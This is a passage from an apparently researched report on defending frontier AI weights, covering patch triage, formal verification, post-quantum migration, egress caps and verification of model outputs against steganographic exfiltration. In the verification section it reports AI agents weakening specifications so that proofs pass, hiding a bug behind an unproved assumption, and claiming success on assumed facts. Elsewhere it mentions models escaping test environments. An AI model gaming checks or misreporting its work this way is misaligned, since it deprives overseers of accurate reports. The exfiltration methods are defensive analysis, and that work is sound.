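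A frontier developer should rank flaws differently from most companies. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363. An ordinary company does well to start with that 1.4%. But a state's private zero-days are not on any public list, so a frontier developer also has to rank flaws by how close they are to the weights.

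Ranking flaws one at a time can also miss the danger they pose in combination. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, both saw Mythos Preview combine several low-severity flaws into a serious attack. An engineer who looks at each flaw separately might reasonably postpone fixing all of them. Agents can test combinations, but no team can test every one, and someone still has to decide which flaws to leave unfixed.

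### From confirmed flaw to accepted patch

At Google, models now generate candidate fixes for most of Chrome's security flaws. One agent proposes several fixes for a flaw and another picks the best, and the two go back and forth much as human reviewers would. Other agents write tests for the fix across the systems Chrome supports, which Google says can save weeks of programmers' time. A programmer then reviews the result.

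Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said in November that AI was worse at creating patches than at exploiting flaws (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Patches are also harder to check than attacks, because an attack either works or it doesn't, while a patch has to stop every version of the attack without breaking anything else.

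Glasswing's open-source results show that fixing flaws can lag far behind finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches, but it also called the low number of patches a genuine problem.

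Six months later, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, with 217 marked as fixed. Almost 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives Anthropic's more favorable count of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects.

The two counts come from different dates and evidently have different scopes. In May, Anthropic's total included thousands of candidates that nobody had checked, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. If the November total also includes unchecked candidates, VulnCheck's comparison is too harsh. But even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched about 12%, close to the 14% of severe reports they had patched in May. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber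 risk enough.

These counts are poor evidence of how fast a company can repair its own software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in the public records. Better evidence comes from Claude Security, an Anthropic product that companies use to scan their own code. In the three weeks after its release, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said this was fast largely because the companies didn't have to wait for volunteers. A frontier developer can likewise fix the code it writes itself without waiting for others, but not the large share it takes from outside suppliers.

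Developers have published very little about reviewing their own systems. Anthropic has said it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and now keeps sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. The number is hard to interpret because EconoTimes, which reported it, doesn't give how many of the issues AI found, how many were serious or how many remain. An "issue" could be anything from a missing update to a flaw that exposes the weights.

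The work also appears to compete with shipping models. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that training and evaluation teams at the leading companies work under enormous time pressure and that their security practices are "not very good". He thinks basic, well-known measures would have stopped the incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. More agents would not have helped much in those cases, because the companies already knew what to do.

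### Installing patches without breaking things

A patch only protects machines that are running it. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can read a fix and work out the flaw before users have the new version. Google now takes one to two days to assess a flaw and write, test and release a fix, and it is trying out two security releases a week. Much of the remaining risk can then come from the wait for users to restart the browser.

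A frontier developer owns its machines, so it can restart them to apply a patch whenever it likes. Its code is also private, so a patch doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers unless they have already broken in. But restarts interrupt service to customers and very expensive training work, so staff will be tempted to put off patching until a convenient time.

Waiting to fix flaws in other people's software is getting riskier. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives suppliers 30 days, down from 90, before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw. The company's reason is that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw no longer stays private for months.

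Patching in a hurry has its own dangers. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, of the company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. The Straits Times published his remarks after a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency.

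The link between AI-driven patching and those outages is mostly conjecture. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the failures were related or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, which it blamed partly on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. The clearest case involves a flaw that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the National Security Agency's systems had not come back up after staff patched it.

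Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months, so a longer test on the day of installation might not have caught it. The agency's trouble came at restart, and a trial on a few machines could well have exposed it. A developer can limit the damage from either kind of failure by installing a patch on a small group of servers first and keeping the old version ready. But going back to the old version also brings back the flaw that the patch fixed.

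If an agent has demonstrated an attack that reaches the weights, the company should install the fix within hours, even if that causes an outage. Other fixes can go through the full set of tests first. Someone with authority over both security and operations has to decide which flaws to fix this quickly, preferably before an emergency.

### Flaws that arrive with new code

Developers keep changing a program while they review it for flaws, and coding agents speed up those changes. Google found that bulk scans couldn't keep up with the pace of work on Chrome, so its tools also check each proposed change. In May, the tools blocked more than 20 flaws before release. A change that is harmless by itself can also expose a weakness in an older, unrelated part of the program.

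A small model shows what this means for the number of flaws left over. Let *a* be the number of flaws that new code adds each month, and *r* the share of all existing flaws that review removes each month. The number left after each month's review settles at

S = a(1 − r)/r.

If a developer's code gains 20 new flaws a month and a monthly review removes half of all the flaws present, the number left after each review settles at 20. If coding agents triple the amount of new code without changing its quality, that number rises to 60. To get back to 20, the review would have to remove 75% of flaws each month instead of 50%.

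The numbers are invented, and agents may well write cleaner code than people do. All flaws in the model are also equally easy to find, while in practice the hard ones accumulate. Still, the model suggests an easy measure, slowing down changes to the few programs that handle the weights, even if the rest of the company's code grows as fast as its agents can write it.

### What an incomplete search leaves

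Suppose the defender removes a share *c* of all flaws in time, and a state holds *k* flaws, any one of which would get it to the weights. The chance that at least one still works is

P = 1 − cᵏ.

| Share of flaws removed | State holds 1 flaw | State holds 5 | State holds 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

If the developer finds and fixes 99% of the flaws in its code instead of 90%, the chance of a break-in by an attacker who knows five flaws falls from 41% to 5%. An attacker who knows fifty, which RAND used as an example of what a state might bring, still has a better than one-in-three chance at 99%.

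The share *c* also has to cover every step of the procedure. If agents find 95% of the flaws, staff correctly patch 95% of those, and 95% of the patches reach the machines in time, the defender has removed only 86% of the flaws.

Layers change the result a great deal. If an attacker has to get through three separate barriers and holds one flaw for each, all three flaws have to survive. At 90% removal the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% for each such chain of flaws. A well-stocked state might hold several flaws for every barrier, though, and then the chance of getting through *m* barriers is

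P = (1 − cᵏ)ᵐ.

If three barriers each start with five flaws, and a search removes each flaw with 90% probability, there is a 7% chance that every barrier still has at least one. With fifty flaws per barrier, the chance is 98%, so the layers hardly help. Raising the removal rate to 99% lowers these chances to about 0.01% and 6%. A developer that faces a large stock of zero-days needs both multiple barriers and a thorough search.

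These calculations assume that whether one flaw survives has no bearing on whether another does. In real searches it does, because if the defender's model has trouble with a certain type of flaw, it will tend to miss every example. In the extreme case, the attacker's flaws either all survive, with a probability of 10%, or all disappear. An attacker who needs any one of five flaws then succeeds 10% of the time instead of 41%, so the dependence helps the defender. But an attacker who needs three in a row to get through a layered system also succeeds 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, which is a hundred times more often.

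The assumption also fails because the flaws a state holds are not a random sample. If the state searches with models like the defender's, the two will find many of the same flaws, and the defender's fixes will remove a larger share of the state's flaws than of flaws in general. The rising rate of rediscovery that Anthropic reports suggests this. But a patient intelligence service that can get a copy of a target's software can run public models over it and save the flaws they miss. If the defender removes 90% of flaws in general but only half of the ones the state has saved, a state with five saved flaws has a 97% chance of success.

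No developer knows its value of *c*, but there are two ways to estimate it. The developer can plant flaws and count how many the agents find, as DARPA did. It can also run two separate searches and compare the results, a method biologists use to count fish. If one search finds 200 flaws, another finds 150 and 120 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 120 = 250. Together the searches found 230 of them, or 92%.

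Both estimates tend to overstate how thorough the search was. Planted flaws resemble the ones people already know about, and two searches with similar models find too many of the same flaws, which makes the total number of flaws look smaller than it is. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, as does adding older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Google says fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of a program.

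Layers of defense work better together when they have different weaknesses. Three programs written and reviewed by the same model may all contain the same flaw if the model fails to detect it. A machine-checked proof, a hardware cap on outgoing data and a two-person approval rule can also fail, but probably not for the same reason as the code review.

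## Rebuilding and proving the code that guards the weights

A search for flaws always leaves some behind, and a well-resourced intelligence service needs only a few. The alternative is to rebuild the most important code so that whole classes of flaw can't occur in it. A developer can make that code as small as possible, write it in a language that prevents common errors, and prove that it obeys the rules for access to the weights. Such proofs used to take so much human time that few teams attempted them. In 2026, AI agents cut that time by a factor of at least 20 in the few cases that allow a comparison. However, a proof covers only the properties someone has specified, and developers have to redo it when the code changes.

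### Making the trusted core small

The trusted core is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the weights to stay safe. Its size depends on the design. A logging tool that can open any file on its machine is part of the core, even if nobody intended it to be. If engineers remove that access, flaws in the tool no longer expose the weights.

A developer can go further and give the key to the encrypted weights to a single small program, a gatekeeper. Backup tools and file servers then handle only encrypted files, so they are no longer part of the core. The core still includes the gatekeeper, the operating system underneath it, the code that loads decrypted weights into the AI chips, and the chips themselves. Shrinking the operating system would remove the most code. Linux has tens of millions of lines, while a minimal kernel, the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs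 apart, can have fewer than ten thousand.

The choice of programming language matters because C, the language of most operating systems, lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. If a program reserves 64 bytes for a user name and copies in 80, the extra 16 overwrite whatever comes next, which could be the list of people allowed to open the weights. Rust prevents this in ordinary code by rejecting some programs and adding checks to others. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, comes with tools that prove before the program runs that the error can't happen. Programmers can switch off these protections when they need to, for example to communicate with hardware, so reviewers should look at those places first. Neither language stops a programmer from writing access-control code that accepts one approval when company policy requires two.

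### Specification, proof and proof checker

Suppose the policy is that no process (a running program) reads the weights without two approvals. A specification states the rule precisely enough for a computer to work with. The policy as worded leaves open whether one person can approve twice, or whether an approval still counts after the person withdraws it. One precise version is

open(*p*) ⇒ there are people *a* ≠ *b* with approved(*a*, *p*) and approved(*b*, *p*).

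In words, whenever process *p* has the weights open, two different people currently approve of it.

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Tests try some sequences of events, while a proof covers all of them. The usual method is to show that the rule holds when the system starts and that no operation can break it:

- At the start, no process has the weights open, so the rule holds.
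- Recording a new approval can't break it.
- Opening the weights can't break it if the gatekeeper first checks for two different approvers.
- Withdrawing an approval does break it if the process already has the weights open.

The proof fails at the last step, and the engineer learns that withdrawing an approval must also cut off access. Tests would miss this unless somebody had thought to withdraw an approval in the middle of a read.

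A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Rocq, Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read it or trust whoever wrote it. This suits AI labor well, because the effort of checking agents' work limits the speed-up on most security tasks, and a proof takes people almost no effort to check. People still have to read the specification.

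### What proof cost people, and what it costs now

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of C took a proof of about 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years of work, including nine on tools and groundwork. At that rate, less than two lines of verified code per person per working day, a million lines would take 2,300 person-years. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) attributes the limited use of such proofs in large systems to this human effort.

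Researchers now use seL4's theorems to test AI. In an earlier benchmark, Selene, the best reported success rate on 340 of them was 27%. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 (52%) with 256 attempts per theorem, and 46% with 64 attempts. Open-weight models can do much worse. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six of them one attempt at each of 100 theorems, and each proved between 0 and 12.

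These rates are weak evidence of whether agents can verify a whole program. People had already divided seL4's proof into theorems, which is a large part of the work. A kernel with only half its theorems proved also has no overall guarantee. Coding agents, however, can run the checker, read its error messages and keep revising for hours.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote and verified cryptographic and network software in SPARK. Three modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees. For one of them, six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of work by a junior developer. That is a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold after counting review and preparing the agents' instructions, but it comes from a single comparison. Most of the proofs show only that the software is free of run-time errors such as out-of-bounds memory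 access. For a few components, including the AES cipher, the proofs also show that the code computes the right result.

The verified code closest to what a frontier developer needs is xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude-based agents to verify the whole kernel, including how it handles multiple processors and sudden power failures.

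| | seL4, proved by people | xv6, proved with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Proof lines per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Human time | About 20 person-years | Two researchers, 102 days |
| Model cost | None | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus cloud machines |

If both researchers worked full time on xv6, they needed about 1/27 as much human time per line as the seL4 team. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' contribution, because the researchers could build on verification tools that did not exist in 2009, and the two proofs establish different things. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

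The agents needed a lot of direction. The researchers' prompts added up to about three times the length of their paper. Several times, an agent spent days adding theorems without getting closer to the goal, until the researchers threw out its work and restated the task. One agent failed to spot a bug and added an unproved assumption that hid it. Late in the project, the researchers learned that a theorem about surviving crashes proved nothing useful, because it assumed the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had noted this in a long design document that nobody had read in full.

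None of these projects covers the chip drivers, network equipment or job schedulers of an AI cluster. The xv6 theorem also doesn't cover data leaks from one process to another, which matter a great deal for guarding weights. People have proved information-flow properties for seL4, a small kernel, but we don't yet know how cheaply agents can do so for a system with AI chips attached.

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked research on AI that writes more secure code fifth in importance among measures for AI security, and formal verification ninth. Ninth seems about right for the whole field, but the xv6 result suggests that a developer could realistically start verifying a gatekeeper of a few thousand lines now.

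### What a proof leaves open

Code can pass every proof and still be wrong if its specification is wrong or incomplete. One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in the formula for making encryption keys in SSH, a protocol for remote logins. The proofs missed the error because nobody had specified the order of the fields. It appeared only when the program failed to communicate with an independent implementation. The two-approval rule could fail in the same way if it counts accounts instead of people, because one employee with two accounts could give both approvals.

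Reading the specification carefully takes considerable effort. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' own definitions, two-thirds the length of the kernel's code, plus about 21,000 lines from the standard description of the processor. Much of this describes hardware, so other projects could reuse it.

Agents can also weaken a specification to make their work easier. Early in the xv6 project, they sometimes changed what a function was supposed to do so that the proof would succeed. Philipp caught an agent telling the prover to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reporting success. A developer should therefore keep specifications in separate files that agents can't edit, and require human approval for any change or new assumption.

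**Faulty hardware.** A proof about software holds only if the chip behaves as its description says. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard description. They also found that the xv6 operating system worked on the emulator its programmers used for testing but would have failed on a processor that followed the specification. Deliberate tampering with chips is a separate problem that requires physical inspection.

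**Timing and power use.** A program that compares a guessed password with the real one and stops at the first wrong character always gives the right answer, but an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password one character at a time. Power use can reveal secrets in a similar way. Philipp tested for timing leaks with separate tools, which can find them but can't prove that none exist.

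If a spy steals two approvers' credentials, the gatekeeper will give the spy access to the weights even if its code works exactly as specified. Proving the code correct makes people and their accounts relatively more attractive targets, so a developer that spends heavily on proof also needs to protect its approvers.

### How much of the infrastructure has to be new

Proof is most useful when the code stays the same for a long time. In *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers how much the code will change once large numbers of AI agents do a company's research. The agents might only submit jobs to a cluster, as human researchers do, while the software that enforces permissions stays mostly unchanged. Or they might rewrite the job scheduler, the operating system and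 the chip drivers, creating a large new attack surface.

Shlegeris is unsure which is more likely but sees several pressures toward rewriting. New hardware needs new code, and some network equipment for AI is designed for its users to program. Faster infrastructure saves expensive computing time. Agents may also work more efficiently if they share machines that human researchers would keep separate, but sharing makes it harder to track which agent has seen what. However, tedious permission rules hinder agents less than people, so the company could make those rules stricter.

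A company may also replace outside software with its own because it fears hidden flaws, and this section recommends doing so for the trusted core. Shlegeris worries that the agents writing the new code might be working against the company. A proof checker helps because it accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, but a malicious agent could still attack the specification or the parts that nobody has proved.

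Even with loyal agents, frequent changes undo finished proofs. The xv6 proof applies to the exact bytes of one compiled kernel, so every change to the code breaks it. An agent repaired the proof within several hours each time, which is fast enough for weekly updates but awkward for an emergency patch. Changing a specification took longest because it could affect proofs throughout the project. A new generation of AI chips could easily require a specification change.

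In practice, the developer can keep the parts that change often outside the trusted core, behind an interface that rarely changes. Researchers can then change their training code every day without changing the core. This works less well for chip drivers, which change with the hardware and handle decrypted weights. For drivers, the developer has to choose between delaying new hardware and running code that nobody has fully verified.

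### When the cryptography itself has to change

Sometimes the developer has to rebuild. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government but did not publicly name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to those standards in several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

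The schedule for moving to quantum-resistant encryption is aggressive. The US government's deadline for its own agencies is 2030, and Google's internal target is 2029, according to Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

A developer uses this cryptography mainly for key exchange and digital signatures. Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or approved a program. If an attacker can forge them, malicious code can pass as approved and run next to the weights. A proof of the gatekeeper would still be valid, but it would no longer protect much, because it depends on the assumption that nobody can forge an approval.

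Outside experts disagree about what the companies found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for certain algorithms, and infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most internet connections, are broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the agency's earlier guidance already excluded those curves, so the list may reveal nothing new. Both recommend replacing key exchange first and signatures soon after.

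Key exchange comes first because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once breaking the key exchange becomes practical. No later upgrade will protect a transfer of weights between two data centers that a spy has already recorded, unless the developer also encrypted the files with a key that never crossed that link. Weights lose value as better models appear, but this limits the damage only if the spy needs several years, rather than a few months, to decrypt them.

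### What the migration involves

R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes the six steps in the NSA's advisory, from an inventory to dealing with equipment that nobody can update. Several involve certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular server, person or company. Computers accept a certificate if they trust the authority that issued it. The table covers the main work and adds the final removal of the old certificates.

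| Step | What agents can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| List every use of cryptography | Reading code, settings and certificates | Getting answers about suppliers' closed products |
| Change key exchange | Editing settings and testing both ends | Waiting for customers and partners to update |
| Set up new certificate authorities | Preparing and testing the software | Deciding who controls the new master keys |
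| Reissue certificates and re-sign software | Most of the routine work | Waiting for the new authorities |
| Update firmware, the software built into devices | Testing updates | Waiting for suppliers, or replacing the device |
| Stop trusting the old certificates | Finding programs that still rely on them | Getting every remaining program ready |

AI labor helps most with the inventory and the code changes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes using language models to find software that contains cryptography. The models run on a company's own machines so that the details stay private. The best evidence for the code changes is a small test in Alquwayfili's *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025), whose 2026 revision includes recent models. Agents had to convert a file-signing program to a post-quantum algorithm.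 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 40 checks in each of four trials, taking three to seven minutes.

Smaller models made 160 attempts at the same task. In twelve, the new program accepted its own signatures but failed the external checks, for example because other software couldn't read its keys. As with the swapped SSH fields, only a comparison with independent software could expose these mistakes. A developer that lets agents change thousands of programs should test each one against software that the same agents didn't write.

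The last row of the table is easy to neglect. Hurst explains that adding a new certificate authority doesn't protect a computer that still trusts the old one, because an attacker who can forge the old authority's signature can still fool it. If one forgotten program still relies on the old authority, the company may have to keep trusting that authority. Hurst cites DNSSEC, a system of signatures for internet addresses, to show how long such changes can take. US agencies were supposed to adopt it by December 2009, but some federal addresses still lack signatures.

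Frontier developers have an advantage over government agencies because they control much of their own software and have plenty of AI labor. They also depend on cloud providers, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were among the eight companies behind Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which called for a faster migration. A deadline in the first half of 2027 therefore looks feasible for most of a developer's own software. It looks much harder to meet for devices with a fixed method of checking firmware signatures, which may need new circuit boards. R Street Institute warns that rushing new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them would cause outages.

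The new algorithms may not be permanent either. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate result that slightly weakens the mathematics behind the two main post-quantum standards. The result is no practical threat, and Valsorda calls it completely theoretical, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. For key exchange, a developer can combine an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. The developer can also make algorithms easier to replace during the migration and, before buying a device, ask the supplier to show how it would change the algorithm that checks the device's firmware.

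## Limiting how much data can leave the data center

An intruder who takes over the computers that run a model still has to get the weights out of the data center. Weights can leave either physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the internet connection (Karvonen 2024, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*). The developer can limit how much data passes through that connection, and the limit holds even if the intruder controls every computer inside. But a popular AI service may send customers as much data in a day or two as its weights contain, and the intruder can hide stolen data in the answers.

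### The arithmetic of a cap

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a data center in a given time. If the weights take up *M* bytes and the cap is *L* bytes a day, a thief who uses the whole cap needs

T = M / L

days. One terabyte at one gigabyte a day takes 1,000 days, and by then newer models will probably have made the stolen one much less valuable. If the thief first compresses the file to a tenth of its size, the theft takes 100 days.

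Limits on outgoing data have to allow for a thief compressing the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of ability. The 16-fold figure comes from a test on a model far smaller than a frontier model, and the evidence for the 100-fold figure is less direct. A cautious developer would still plan for a factor of 100.

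| Cap per day | One terabyte, uncompressed | 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 100 days | 10 days |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 2 terabytes | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes |

Recording which token a model chose takes about two bytes, so one gigabyte holds roughly 500 million tokens. That could be enough for the isolated enclaves in the SL5 draft, where most of the model's output stays inside. But a public service that produces a trillion output tokens a day sends out two terabytes of legitimate traffic, so its cap can't be lower than the one in the bottom row of the table.

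Current services are at least that busy. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that other companies' programs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute with Google's models in October, or 46 trillion a day. Most of these are probably input, which doesn't have to leave the data center. A reader commenting on Rinberg's *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimated that output makes up about 10% of such totals. On that assumption, Google sends out about nine terabytes a day, or 900 gigabytes from each site if the traffic is split evenly among ten data centers.

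The figures for a single model are similar. Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion tokens in its first 16 days, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). If a tenth of those were output, the model sent out about 1.2 terabytes a day, so a cap just high enough to allow this traffic would delay the theft of a two-terabyte file by less than two days. Spreading the traffic over several sites doesn't help if an intruder can get into all of them, because they can take a different piece of the file from each.

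A thief can't use the whole cap without being noticed, though, because customers would stop getting answers. Brown and colleagues assume instead that the thief opens customer accounts and hides data in the answers those accounts receive. If the accounts receive *A* bytes a day, a share *s* of which can carry hidden data, and the thief compresses the file by a factor *c*, the theft takes

T = M / (c × A × s)

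days. Suppose the accounts receive 1% of a two-terabyte daily flow and a tenth of that can carry hidden data. An uncompressed terabyte then takes 500 days, and a file 16 times smaller takes 31. If the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from under 1% to 73%.

### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

A developer can set a tighter cap by compressing the answers before they leave. Rinberg's post describes doing this with a less sensitive language model, keeping one copy inside the data center and one outside. The model predicts each next token. Tokens to which it assigns a high probability take up almost no space, and only unlikely ones take up much.

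Ordinary compression software reduces text to about a third of its size. In tests on real chatbot conversations, a small language model reduced the text to 18% of its size, and to 9% after additional training on the relevant topic. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI outputs about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about one terabyte. If the data center capped outgoing data at just enough to carry that text compressed to 9%, stealing the model would take 11 days, compared with one day if the text were uncompressed. But if the thief made the weights 16 times smaller, the theft would again take less than a day.

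Stronger compression changes the answers. When the model rewrote its answers to math and coding problems as briefly as possible, they shrank to about 3% of their original size. In a more extreme scheme, a weak model outside the data center attempts the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions, and the strong model inside sends out only the answers. The questions are never sent in, because the computers inside can run the same weak model and work out what it would ask. This scheme fixed 23% to 72% of the weak model's failures on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, so it isn't ready for paying customers.

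### Checking that the answers are really the model's

A thief who controls the computer running a model can hide data in text that reads normally, a technique called steganography. For example, where "big" and "large" fit equally well, the thief can make the model write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. In 2024, Karvonen proposed flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability. This catches pages of raw numbers, but not data hidden in careful word choices.

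Inference verification means recomputing a sample of a model's outputs to check that they came from the model and carry no hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model's apparently random choices can be repeated. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore largely work out what the output should have been.

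The check has five steps:

1. A gateway between the model and the internet records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the records.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through its own trusted copy of the model to get the probabilities at every position.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and scores how plausible each token in the answer is as the model's honest choice.
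5. The security team investigates answers, customers or machines with too many implausible tokens.

The method assumes that the thief fully controls the computers running the model and also controls some customers. It depends on several other parts of the system being secure.

| What the developer has to trust | What a thief could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the right code and leaks nothing itself | Switch off the check, or steal the server's copy of the weights |
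| The log is complete and nobody can alter it | Send answers that nobody checks |
| Nobody can predict which answers the server will check | Hide data only in the others |
| Nobody can choose or influence the seeds | Pick seeds that make an honest model write the hidden message |
| Data leaves only as answers to recorded prompts | Signal in other ways, such as by varying the delay between words |

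Exact matching fails because a model can give different outputs for the same prompt and seed. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order depends partly on how many other requests the computer is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 5% of the points in the resulting texts, the model continued in two different ways, and at 0.2% in more than two. On a computer they controlled, a small Llama model varied at only 0.2% of the points.

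At each position in an answer, the verifier takes the tokens the customer received up to that point and checks whether the next one is plausible. It doesn't write a new answer, because one different token can change the rest of the text.

**Setting the threshold.** Each token's score estimates how likely the honest model was to choose it, given the seed and normal rounding differences. To set the threshold, Rinberg and colleagues scored about 250,000 tokens from honest runs. A threshold at the 1st percentile of those scores wrongly flags about 1% of honest tokens. A more lenient threshold raises fewer false alarms but gives the thief more tokens to choose from. If *n* tokens are acceptable at a position, the thief can send at most log₂ *n* bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two.

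In these experiments, about one token in 50 had more than one acceptable choice. If there are two choices each time, the thief can send one bit every 50 tokens, compared with about 16 bits per token without the check. However, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score, so the researchers added a second test, which treats a low-scoring token as less serious if it is among the model's top few guesses.

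For the Qwen model, the check left the thief less than 0.5% of the capacity available without it, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. This is a worst-case bound for a thief who stays below the threshold, and a real thief would probably take longer.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the introduction. Both rates are per token. A 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day and checks 1% of them would get 100 million false alarms a day at the higher rate and one million at the lower. Nobody can investigate even a million a day individually, so the developer has to look for patterns across many answers.

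**The cost.** Rinberg and colleagues describe the additional cost as minimal. Reading a finished answer takes less computing than writing it, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. Checking 1% of answers should therefore add less than 1% to the computing bill, plus the cost of separate, well-protected machines. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. But one suspicious message may not be enough to recognize a theft, and having the same chance of including at least 100 requires a sample of about 12,500.

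Compression weakens this defense too. If the thief makes the file 16 times smaller, the theft takes 12 or 13 days instead of 200, and if the file is 100 times smaller, it takes two. These figures assume the thief receives every answer the service sends. If the thief's accounts receive only 1% of the output, even the smallest file takes 200 days. Checking the identity of heavy users therefore helps protect the weights, although a state might have access to a large legitimate customer.

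Sampling also detects a theft only after some data has left. If an intruder takes a small piece from each of 10,000 servers at once, the whole file could be gone before anyone reads the alert. The cap limits how much can leave before staff respond. Rinberg and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses one. A developer could also hold back every answer until it passes the check, but it would then have to pay to verify them all.

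The largest model in these tests had 30 billion parameters, and all the models generated text in the standard way. Many services speed up their models by having a smaller one draft the text, which could give a thief more choices that the check would accept. Images, audio and video would need a different check, and they are so large that a cap loose enough to allow them would hardly slow a thief.

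### Protecting the weights inside the machine

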